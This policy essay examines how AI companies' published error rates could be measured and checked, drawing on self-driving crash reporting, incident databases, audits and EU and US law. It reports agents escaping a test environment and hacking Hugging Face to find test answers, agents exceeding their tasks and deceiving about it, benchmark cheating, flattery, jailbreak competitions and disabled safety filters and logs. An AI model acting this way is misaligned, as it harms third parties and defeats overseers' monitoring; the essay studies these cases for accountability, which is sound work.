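Consumer Watchdog's *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel* compares some early reports. Waymo reported 124 failures in 635,868 miles, or one every 5,100 miles. Delphi reported 178 in 3,125 miles, or one every 18 miles. The gap of nearly 300 times could reflect worse cars, harder routes, less mature equipment or stricter reporting. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) notes that the state hadn't defined the requirement precisely enough to get uniform and complete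 reports. Eight companies had to clarify vague reports for 2017, according to Consumer Watchdog.

A company's rate could also fall without its cars improving. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that drivers may take over less often as they come to trust a car, and that a company may change the threshold at which the system switches itself off. A company could even tell its test drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would improve its figures but make its tests more dangerous.

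The reports also left out the cars that most people rode in. California's Department of Motor Vehicles explains in a press release, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), that the reports excluded driving on private roads, in other states and in simulations, as well as all driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs before it can charge passengers. The department adds that it did not design the reports to compare companies.

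By September 2025, Waymo was making more than a million passenger trips a month in California, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). During a power cut in San Francisco that December, its cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. The Department of Motor Vehicles had been learning about stranded cars only from social media and the news.

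In April 2026, California replaced disengagement reports with more specific ones. Companies must now report stranded driverless cars, system failures, crashes and total miles, both in testing and in commercial service. During testing, they must also report sudden braking on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. Braking counts as sudden if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second while decelerating at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second.

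Applying that definition takes no judgement, but a company can tune its cars around it. A car that brakes at 4.9 metres per second squared stays out of the report, even if braking harder would have been safer. The crash reports make this less tempting, because a company whose cars brake too gently would probably have to report more crashes.

The new category of system failures still leaves room for judgement. A test driver's takeover counts only if the driver was responding to a malfunction that stopped the system from driving reliably. If a car misjudges a cyclist's speed and the driver grabs the wheel, the company has to decide whether the car malfunctioned. The California DMV says in its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* that it made the change after commenters argued that disengagement reports could burden companies with routine events unrelated to safety. The complaint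 was reasonable, but the narrower definition may also exclude some near misses.

### When better monitoring makes a company look worse

The US road safety agency, NHTSA, has required companies to report certain crashes since 2021. The rule covers automated driving systems, as well as driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a human driver stays alert. A crash counts if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds beforehand. Companies have five days to report a crash in which someone died or went to hospital, an airbag opened, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated systems, they also have five days to report any crash that led to a tow, and they must report most lesser crashes monthly.

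NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that manufacturers with better crash detection may report more crashes. Some manufacturers receive data from the car as soon as an airbag opens, while others learn of a crash only if the owner contacts them. If two manufacturers each had 100 reportable crashes, and one learned of 95 and the other of 30, the one with better detection would appear to have about three times as many crashes.

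NHTSA deals with part of this problem by defining "notice" of a crash broadly. A company must report a crash it learns about from a customer, a news story or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't verified the details. This stops companies from ignoring crashes they have heard about, but it doesn't make them look for others. After the first report, a company must pass on new information it receives but needn't gather more. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) criticises the government for revising the rule that year without doing much about underreporting.

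The public also can't turn the counts into rates, because companies don't have to report how many cars they have on the road or how far those cars travel. NHTSA declined to add mileage in its notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* (May 2026), saying that the order is an early warning system and that the agency can ask for mileage when it investigates. The agency credits the reports with informing many investigations into driver assistance, so even counts without rates have been useful. NHTSA is planning a permanent rule, and Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements* reports that it may require companies to disclose fleet sizes and mileage.

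Mileage would not correct for differences in how well companies detect crashes. Waymo has both detailed crash data and its own mileage, so its researchers could compare crashes over 7.14 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers. But Lin and colleagues note that the company with the best data also has an interest in the result.

### Lawsuits, rivals and attackers

AI developers have the same reason not to search too thoroughly for errors. If a company improves its monitor, its published error rate rises even though the model hasn't changed. Better monitoring may also create evidence for people who sue the company.

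The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege in *Raine v. OpenAI* that its moderation system had flagged 377 messages in his conversations for self-harm content. That count supports their argument that OpenAI could have known he was in danger, though they could have sued without it.

Those flags were internal records, so the case is better evidence of the risk of measuring than of the risk of publishing. Courts can also order companies to hand over unpublished data, as one did with ChatGPT conversations in the New York Times case. Publishing a rate does add some risk, because people can cite it without waiting for a court order, and it proves that the company knew about a problem. But a rate of 20 bad replies per 100,000 can't establish that a particular reply harmed a particular person.

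Rivals and critics can also use the figures against the companies that publish them. Consumer Watchdog cited companies' own disengagement reports as evidence that self-driving cars weren't ready for the road, and it would have had less to cite from a company that reported less. For AI, a breakdown by type of use could show competitors which customers a developer serves badly.

NHTSA handles trade secrets in crash reports by letting companies request confidentiality for only three items: the driving system's version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. It publishes the rest, except for personal details. An AI developer could similarly publish its error rates and keep its traffic volumes and grading prompts secret. But without the prompts, readers couldn't tell whether the developer had made its grader more lenient.

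The risk from attackers depends on how detailed the figures are. Knowing that 2% of a chatbot's replies contain a factual error doesn't help anyone write malware. But if attackers knew that disguised requests for malware succeed 4% of the time in one language and 0.1% in the others, they would know which language to use. A developer could publish the combined figure and give the breakdown to a regulator, or delay the breakdown until it had fixed the weakness. Outsiders would then have to trust the regulator to make sure the developer fixed the weakness. For broad categories the extra risk is small, since OpenAI's system cards already show how often its models fail on challenging prompts about harassment, extremism and other subjects.

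### Requiring companies to measure

If a law requires companies to publish only the rates they already calculate, the easiest way to avoid publishing a bad rate is to stop calculating it. Requiring companies to measure the rate would remove this option. The law would also have to set a minimum sample size and make each company publish its grader's recall, or a company could comply with a grader that misses most failures.

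Publishing recall would also protect companies that look carefully for failures, because readers could correct each company's rate for the failures its grader misses. A company could still exaggerate its recall by testing the grader on obvious failures, so someone outside the company would need to check the figure. Companies that now delete conversations unread would also have to start analysing them, which would reduce their users' privacy.

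Lawmakers could reduce the legal risk by barring plaintiffs from using a published rate as proof of fault if the company followed the required method in good faith. An injured user could still rely on the conversation and the company's internal records. But she would lose a simple way to show that the company knew how often its product failed and released it anyway, which might be her best evidence.

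A narrower rule could protect measuring and publishing while letting courts consider what the company did about the result. That would be fairer to injured users but less reassuring to companies. Courts would also have to decide what counts as good faith, which would be difficult when a company can defend almost every choice that lowered its rate. Neither rule would stop a competitor from using the published rate in an advertisement.

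## Incident reports and independent checks

Much of what the public knows about AI failures comes from news stories, lawsuits and users' complaints. Several organisations collect such cases in incident databases. These databases record harms that a sample of conversations would miss, but they can't show how often a product fails or whether a company's published error rate is right. The better methods for checking that rate depend on access that companies can refuse.

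### How the databases find cases

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes three well-known collections. The AI Incident Database accepts outside submissions. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers AI headlines from news sites around the world. The MIT AI Risk Repository labels cases from the AI Incident Database using its own risk framework and publishes them in a spreadsheet.

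The three counts are not independent. MIT's cases come from the AI Incident Database, where most entries are news events, and the OECD's software also searches for news. A case that appears in all three may come from a single newspaper article.

The AI Incident Database has recorded more than 1,000 incidents. Dai and colleagues give the example of Incident 1075, in which police in New Orleans used banned facial recognition software. This is one entry regardless of how many faces the police scanned, and the harm came from using the software at all rather than from a particular wrong match. Dai and colleagues note that incident collections generally focus on misuse, and that adding up their entries gives only approximate frequencies of news events by type and severity.

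News coverage leaves out most everyday errors. A reporter might write about a lawyer who cites cases invented by an AI in court, but not about a tenant who gets the wrong deadline for contesting an eviction from an AI, hears the right one from a neighbour and files in time.

### Why a count of incidents is not a rate

The number of incidents in a database depends on three things:

recorded incidents = total uses × failure rate × share of failures that someone reports.

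The table shows two years for an invented product.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total uses | 1 billion | 4 billion |
| Rate of serious failure | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 20 million |
| Serious failures | 100 | 200 |
| Share that someone reports | 5% | 10% |
| Recorded incidents | 5 | 20 |

The count quadruples even though each use has become half as risky. To calculate the failure rate from 20 incidents, a reader would need the company's figure for total uses and the share of failures that someone reports, which nobody knows. That share can jump when a lawsuit or scandal makes editors interested in chatbots. It probably also differs between products, because a wrong answer from ChatGPT makes a better story than the same answer from a little-known chatbot.

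Reports of vaccine side effects have similar problems, but health authorities know roughly how many doses people have received. They can therefore search VAERS, the US reporting system, for side effects that people report more often than a baseline would predict, such as heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination. If AI companies published their total use, researchers would have one of the two missing numbers.

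A total is useful only if readers know what it covers. In 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs of its models and reported three security incidents, or about 2 per 100,000 runs. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Representative Casar complained that Anthropic had not fully explained which period, models and types of test the runs covered, or confirmed that there were no other incidents. Without those details, readers cannot tell whether that rate applies to risky tests, easy ones or a mixture.

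### What incident reports catch

Incident reports are most useful for rare, severe failures, which a random sample will probably miss. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a product that handles a billion conversations a day would have 100 failures daily, and one injured person who sues or contacts a journalist is enough to reveal the problem.

Incident reports also cover harm that happens after the conversation ends. Suppose a chatbot encourages a woman to stop taking her epilepsy medicine. She thanks it, and two weeks later she has a seizure while driving and crashes. A grader might flag the bad advice, but no log records the crash. Adam Raine's parents, who sued OpenAI after his death, could connect his conversations with what happened to him. Some people harmed by AI never use it themselves, such as someone the police misidentify from a photograph.

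Some failures happen outside user traffic. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), an article on cheating by AI agents, mentions the case. Even an accurate error rate for ChatGPT users would not include the incident.

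METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has collected cases of this kind in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. Eighteen come from its own tests of models' abilities. In 25 incidents, an agent both went beyond what it was supposed to do and was deceptive about it, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user who looked closely. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. That is encouraging for efforts to measure such failures, but the collection contains only incidents that somebody found, and an agent that had erased the evidence would be much less likely to appear in it.

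### Pooling users' reports

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users complained online that the new version flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues use the case to argue that users notice failures that a company's tests miss, and that somebody should collect their reports systematically.

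Dai and colleagues propose aggregated individual reporting, in which people who use an AI system, or are affected by it, report what went wrong. Whoever runs the scheme pools the reports over time and acts when they form a pattern. The scheme could be run by the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body such as a government or charity. The researchers say no public scheme of this kind for AI is in mainstream use.

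One of their examples is an AI scribe that writes up doctors' appointments. A single wrong note could be a fluke, but pooled reports might show that the scribe tends to make mistakes when patients must take a medicine on a schedule. The hospital could then warn its doctors and tell the developer. An incident database would probably miss this, because no single wrong note would make the news.

Social media already works as a crude incident-reporting scheme, but it favours problems that make good posts. Users posted about the flattery because it affected almost everyone and was often funny. A fault that affected only people writing in Welsh about their pensions would probably attract few posts and could last for months.

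Even a well-run scheme wouldn't produce an error rate, because most people don't report problems, but it could suggest where failures cluster. If medicines on a schedule appear in 5% of the scribe's notes but 30% of the reports, they are over-represented by a factor of six. Some of that may be because doctors take dosing errors more seriously than misspelled names, so the hospital would still have to check a sample of notes.

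### Reporting flaws to developers

People who find a flaw in an AI system often don't know where to report it. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes a proposal from the paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by MIT doctoral student Shayne Longpre and colleagues from Stanford and other institutions. Longpre says people now either email the developer and may never hear back, or shame it on social media, and that neither ensures the developer fixes the flaw.

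Longpre and colleagues borrow three ideas from computer security. They want a standard form for reporting flaws, so that developers can reproduce a problem and decide how urgent it is. They also want companies to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or close their accounts, since many companies' terms discourage outsiders from probing their models. They propose a Disclosure Coordination Center to keep a public record of known flaws and what developers did about them.

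The coordination centre would be the most useful of these for checking companies' claims. Ruth Appel, another of the researchers, points out that a flaw in one model often exists in others built in a similar way, so a report about one company's chatbot could prompt tests of its rivals' products. The centre's records would also show which companies left known flaws unfixed. But readers could not use them to work out how often users encountered those flaws, because a researcher who reports one jailbreak may have tried 5,000 prompts to find it.

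### Failures that nobody reports

Users can report only the failures they notice. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for failures in 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. It found failures in 62,557 conversations. In 79% of these, the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. In 12%, the failure was visible from the user's reactions, and the remaining 9% were mixed. Even if users had reported every visible or mixed failure, which is very optimistic, their reports would have covered only 21% of the failures it found.

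In some cases, the chatbot confidently gave a wrong answer and the user accepted it. In others, it answered a slightly different question from the one the user asked, and neither side pointed this out. In the most common pattern, which Potts and Sudhof call the walkaway, the user abruptly stopped replying.

The 79% overstates how many failures users missed. Someone who leaves without comment may have recognised a bad answer and gone to a search engine. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message and so had no chance to react to the reply. In longer conversations, the share of invisible failures fell to 50%, still enough to make complaints a poor basis for estimating an error rate.

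The number of failures is also uncertain. Two AI models agreed on 94% of labels for whether and how a conversation had failed, but both used the same short summary of signals, such as whether the user had expressed frustration. When each read the conversations directly, they agreed on 86%, and neither figure measures how often the labels were correct.

Potts and Sudhof then had four newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message requests. The newer models failed much less often, which is informative. Most of their failures were again invisible, but that was almost inevitable because the original users never saw the new replies, so they couldn't object to them.

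### Four ways to check a company's rate

Neither incident reports nor complaints can confirm that a company's published error rate is correct. Four other methods could do part of the job.

| Method | What outsiders see | What they can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying public conversations | Old public prompts and a model's new replies | Whether a published rate is roughly plausible | Few of the conversations resemble agents' work |
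| Outside tests | A model's behaviour on set tasks | Whether one model misbehaves more than another | The tasks are not a sample of real use |
| Secure access for researchers | Totals from real conversations | Questions that the company has not asked | Researchers can't read the replies |
| Audit | Logs, graders and staff | The published rate itself | A company that invites an auditor can stop doing so |

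### Replaying public conversations

When OpenAI used about 100,000 WildChat conversations for deployment simulation, its estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when it used its own traffic. The WildChat estimates were right about which of two models was better 63.9% of the time, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Some errors are much larger than the average. Sheahan and Carroll report that 95% of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the real rate. Suppose a company publishes a harassment rate of 10 per 100,000 replies and a university's replay gives 60. The university couldn't conclude anything from that sixfold gap, because an error of that size is within the normal range. If the replay gave 500, the university would have good reason to ask the company to explain.

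The replay detected calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in production. This is impressive because the fault was new to that model, so the old conversations could not have contained it. Outsiders would do worse on failures that show up mainly in a model's chain of thought, which companies usually keep private. Without it, the replay's error for concealed uncertainty was about three times as large.

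WildChat also captures little of how people use AI now. About 67% of the conversations in the test had only one or two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. A newer public collection that included long tasks and file edits would make the method far more useful for checking claims about agents, but people may be reluctant to donate conversations that contain their employer's code.

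Researchers can run the same prompts on several companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll collected replies to 10,000 prompts from 15 models made by four companies, then had GPT-5.4 Thinking judge whether each reply showed any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models had been tested with Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations to provoke misbehaviour, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models the same way.

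Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. When they used o3 as the judge, only 5 of 105 pairs changed order. But o3 is also an OpenAI model, so the two judges could share the same bias. A university could repeat the exercise with judges from several companies. It would have no production data for the other companies, though, and the error factors that OpenAI measured on its own models might not apply to their models.

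### Outside tests

A company could train its models on WildChat, because anyone can download it. Gray Swan, an AI security company, avoids this problem by keeping its test questions private. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, publishes reports on 78 models and results from 17 benchmarks. InternetUA notes that most public data on the safety of AI models come from the developers' own evaluations.

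One of the benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Every model faced the same scenarios, so the differences can't come from one company having more difficult users.

Like other test scores, the 0.8% wasn't measured on real users' tasks, so if OpenAI published an observed cheating rate of 0.1%, readers couldn't use the tracker to confirm or refute it. The results are more useful for checking how agents rank against each other. If a developer reported that its agents cheated less often than Astra, but Gray Swan found them cheating in half of all runs, buyers would have reason to doubt the developer's grader.

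Gray Swan also runs competitions in which people try to break models' safeguards. In one held in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded in 2.8% of them. Only about a quarter of the participants succeeded at least once. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least resistant. The participants spent a fortnight trying to win a prize, so these figures are useful to a bank that expects attacks on its chatbot, but they don't measure how often models fail with ordinary customers.

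### Researchers with access to real conversations

In spring 2026, Anthropic let groups from Stanford University, the University of Oxford and METR study Claude's real traffic through Clio, its tool for summarising conversations. Each group chose its own questions and received totals from roughly 250,000 conversations. Anthropic believes this was the first time outsiders had run public, independent studies on an AI company's own usage data.

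None of the groups set out to measure an error rate. The Stanford group found that over half the conversations involved consequential tasks, which affect other people or are hard to undo. This matters for interpreting error rates because a wrong answer does more harm when someone acts on it. The Oxford group studied how people feel when they use Claude, and METR is estimating how much time coding agents save.

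Anthropic's contracts let it review the groups' results only for accuracy, users' privacy, its own confidential information, and details that could help people break its rules. The groups could still publish findings that embarrassed the company. In a study of error rates, the accuracy review would be the most sensitive of these, because a company could object to almost any unfavourable rate by claiming that the grader was wrong. An outside referee could settle such disputes.

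The arrangement also makes graders hard to check. A researcher could ask Claude to label every reply in which it gave wrong legal advice, and compare the total with Anthropic's figure. But if both totals came from Claude's labels and nobody could read the replies, they might agree because Claude made the same mistakes both times. METR dealt with a similar problem by checking Claude's estimates of how long coding tasks take against known times from an earlier study of developers. To check an error rate, researchers could include a few thousand conversations that experts had already marked, and see how many of the known errors Claude found.

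Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive, mainly because of the privacy and legal reviews. It hasn't decided how many more studies it can support.

### What an auditor could do

An auditor with full access could draw its own sample of replies and have people grade it. Suppose a company reports that 3% of replies contain a major factual error. If the auditor checks 2,000 random replies and finds such errors in 100 of them, its estimate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 6%. The company's figure is then too low, unless the two define a major error differently. For rare failures, a sample of 2,000 is far too small, so the auditor would have to check the company's grader instead.

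Companies have begun to give auditors access, but for purposes other than checking error rates. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was starting to receive access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. It gives outsiders this access partly because it can't publish some safety-relevant information, such as details that would help attackers. An error rate is much easier to publish, so the auditor's job would be to confirm a published number.

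There is some evidence that an outside reviewer with inside information will criticise a company publicly. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. After reading the argument and unpublished material from Anthropic, METR wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support that conclusion.

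*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's published expectations for outside assessors include giving the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This delay is reasonable for a security hole that criminals could exploit, but it makes less sense for an error rate, which describes replies that users have already received. A company could add that it has since fixed the problem, but it shouldn't be able to replace the rate with a newer, lower one.

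### When the logs are incomplete

An auditor who relied on a company's logs could confirm a wrong figure. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a relevant failure that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, some of Anthropic's safety filters did not work on the platforms where contractors test and rate its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated roughly 133 million exchanges.

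A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the filters' blocking and the recording of their flags. Anyone who counted recorded flags would have found none in 133 million exchanges and might have concluded that there was nothing to flag. The gap affected contractors' traffic, not customers', so it wouldn't have changed an error rate for ordinary users. But a similar setting on a customer product would make that product's published error rate too low.

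Anthropic could investigate because it still had the raw transcripts. Claude Sonnet 5 searched them and flagged 1,197 as high-risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic said finding this gap made it more likely that there were others it did not know about.

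METR's review of the February report wouldn't have revealed this gap, because the review covered a different section. Anthropic now admits that the February report hadn't considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. An auditor checks the traffic a company shows it, so someone also has to look for traffic that is missing. One way is to compare the number of replies the servers sent, perhaps from billing records, with the number that reached the grader. If the servers sent 1 billion replies and the grader received 930 million, the company would have to account for the other 7%. The auditor could also send messages that should trigger a flag and see whether they appear in the logs.

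Outside tips can also reveal gaps. In April 2026, a tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models they weren't assigned to. The flaw had been exploitable for several weeks, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the newsletter writer thezvi welcomed the disclosures, many of them voluntary, on the assumption that Anthropic was not leaving out the worst. The Next Web reports that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Rivals may have no such gaps, or they may not have looked. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can demand an outside audit of the risk reports but had not done so when the August report came out.

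### Who pays the checkers, and who talks to them

Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are expanding their work with outside evaluators amid doubts about the science and the evaluators' independence. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Evaluators can also have less direct financial ties to developers. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, discloses in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 38% of its 2025 revenue came from unrestricted personal donations by employees of the two companies, 32% from Anthropic's and 6% from OpenAI's. Transluce received nothing from AI developers themselves and has carried out no paid evaluations.

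Transluce's policy follows AEF-1, a standard from a group of evaluators called the AI Evaluator Forum. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard has serious loopholes. Its employment check misses evaluators who recently worked for the company or have a job offer from it. The standard also can't stop an evaluator from softening its findings in the hope of being invited back.

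Better disclosure could close the first loophole. The second is harder to close, because it exists whenever access is voluntary, even if the evaluator has no financial ties. METR's experience is mildly reassuring, since METR criticised Anthropic's February report and still received deeper access in October. A smaller evaluator that depended on one company for most of its work might not risk such criticism.

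Auditors also need employees to explain what the logs leave out, and a dispute at OpenAI shows how difficult this can be. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that the company objected to the manner of communicating with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job.

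The public accounts don't settle who is right. A company needs rules about confidential information, but an auditor can't learn much from staff who are afraid to answer its questions. An audit contract could reduce the conflict by listing which employees may speak to the auditor, which subjects they may discuss and who decides when a question falls outside the list.

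## What the law requires, and who sees the figures

None of the main AI laws in the EU, California, New York and Illinois requires developers to publish a general error rate measured on real traffic. Some require companies to monitor their products, report serious incidents or give business customers accuracy figures. But a company can usually choose not to calculate a rate for ordinary errors, and auditors can confirm a rate only if somebody has calculated it.

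### Monitoring high-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex I covers AI in products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices. Annex III covers AI for sensitive purposes such as hiring, exam marking and credit scoring. Classification depends mainly on the purpose intended by the provider, the company that puts the system on the market. A general chatbot is therefore usually not high-risk, even if many people ask it about medical symptoms such as chest pains.

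Providers of high-risk systems must collect and analyse performance data for as long as each system is in use. The European Commission's *Article 72* currently specifies no metric or minimum sample. A company that sells exam-marking software could measure how often teachers overturn its marks, or it could argue that spot checks and schools' complaints are enough. Its monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation it keeps for the authorities, and the public sees neither the plan nor the results.

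The Digital Omnibus on AI, an EU regulation amending the Act, entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Article 72 has applied since August 2, 2026, but ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* shows that the rules defining high-risk systems, and the requirements those systems must meet, start only on December 2, 2027 for Annex III and August 2, 2028 for Annex I. So companies must already monitor compliance with requirements that don't yet bind them. A provider could argue that it has no high-risk system until the definition applies. Digital Policy Alert's *European Union*, an entry in a tracker of technology law, gives a stricter reading, treating the monitoring and incident duties as already in force for products in the first part of Annex I.

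The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. The amendment also postponed the template for monitoring plans. The original Act required the European Commission to adopt a binding template by February 2026, while the amended version calls for guidance, including a template, by September 2, 2027. That template would be the natural place to set a common way of counting errors, so providers will design their own for about another nine months.

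Article 73 deals with serious incidents. These are events that lead to a death, serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The provider must tell the national authority once it finds a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, part of a copy of the Act that this nonprofit maintains, gives the outer limits, counted from when the provider learns of the incident:

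- 15 days in most cases
- 10 days for a death
- two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure

The provider must then investigate, and must inform the authority before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. The national authority passes the report to the Commission, but the article does not provide for public access to it.

The Commission was supposed to issue guidelines on Article 73 by August 2025. It published a draft and a reporting template the following month (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025), but no final version seems to have followed. Guidelines could settle how strong the evidence of a causal link has to be. Such evidence is hard to get when the harm comes from wrong advice. If a man takes too much of a heart drug after asking a chatbot, his doctor may record an overdose without learning about the chatbot.

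### Accuracy figures for business customers

The Act also requires providers to give accuracy figures to deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system in their work. Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, the instructions for use must state the accuracy that the provider tested and that deployers can expect, the metrics used, and any known circumstances that could change that accuracy. When appropriate, they must also cover performance for the groups of people on whom the deployer will use the system. For example, a bank buying a credit-scoring tool might learn that the tool is less accurate for people with short credit histories.

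This figure is a test result and a forecast, not an observed rate. If monitoring later showed that the credit-scoring tool made twice as many mistakes as expected, the provider could hardly keep describing the old figure as what customers can expect. But the article doesn't require the provider to report the new rate every quarter or to describe how it measured that rate.

Some of these figures will become public. Providers of most Annex III systems must register them in an EU database, and the European Commission's *Annex VIII* requires providers to submit the instructions for use and keep them up to date. The instructions contain the accuracy figure, so a job applicant could in principle look up the expected accuracy of the software that rejected her. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring a public error rate. Providers of systems for policing, migration and border control don't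 have to submit instructions, and the registration duty doesn't cover medical devices or other Annex I products. It doesn't cover a general chatbot either, unless its maker intends it for one of the purposes listed in Annex III.

A business that turns a general chatbot into a high-risk product becomes the provider. The amended Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), then requires the original developer to tell the business about "known limitations and failure modes". This information could help a company building a tool that decides which patients to see first. However, the developer has no such duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and one sentence in its terms of use could be enough to do this.

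### The most capable models

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Their developers must test them, reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* includes a clause that keeps information received by the AI Office confidential.

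The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) explains how a developer can meet these duties. Companies that sign it promise to monitor models after release, and the suggested methods include user feedback, rewards for finding flaws, and privacy-protecting analysis of logs. They send the AI Office a report on each model and, for their most capable models, normally update it at least every six months. They publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information from it.

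The code would be a good way to report error rates in confidence, because it already combines monitoring with regular reports. But it concentrates on four dangers: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and large-scale harmful manipulation. A developer must also consider other large-scale risks, including those to public health, so very widespread bad medical advice might qualify, but a chatbot that gives tenants the wrong deadline for contesting an eviction almost certainly wouldn't. The code is also voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that companies may show compliance by other means.

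Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules and fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has focused on hacking. Two days before the powers began, Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026) reported that senior Commission officials, after incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models, said developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by November the Commission was questioning both companies about safety incidents.

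The reporting duty may not cover even dramatic incidents. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was reportable, but that future incidents may not be. If lawyers can disagree about whether the duty covers agents that break into another company's computers, a gradual rise in wrong answers is unlikely to be reported to the AI Office.

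The Commission has tried to make companies less afraid to report. Its template for incidents involving the most capable models includes a statement that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. A law on error rates could include the same statement, but an injured user could still cite the figure.

### Laws in California, New York and Illinois

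California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. From 2027 the office will publish a yearly summary of these reports that doesn't name companies.

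A chatbot that harms 500 people in 500 separate conversations could fall outside this law, because no single incident is large enough. The threshold makes sense for a law about disasters, but most of the harm from everyday errors comes from many small incidents.

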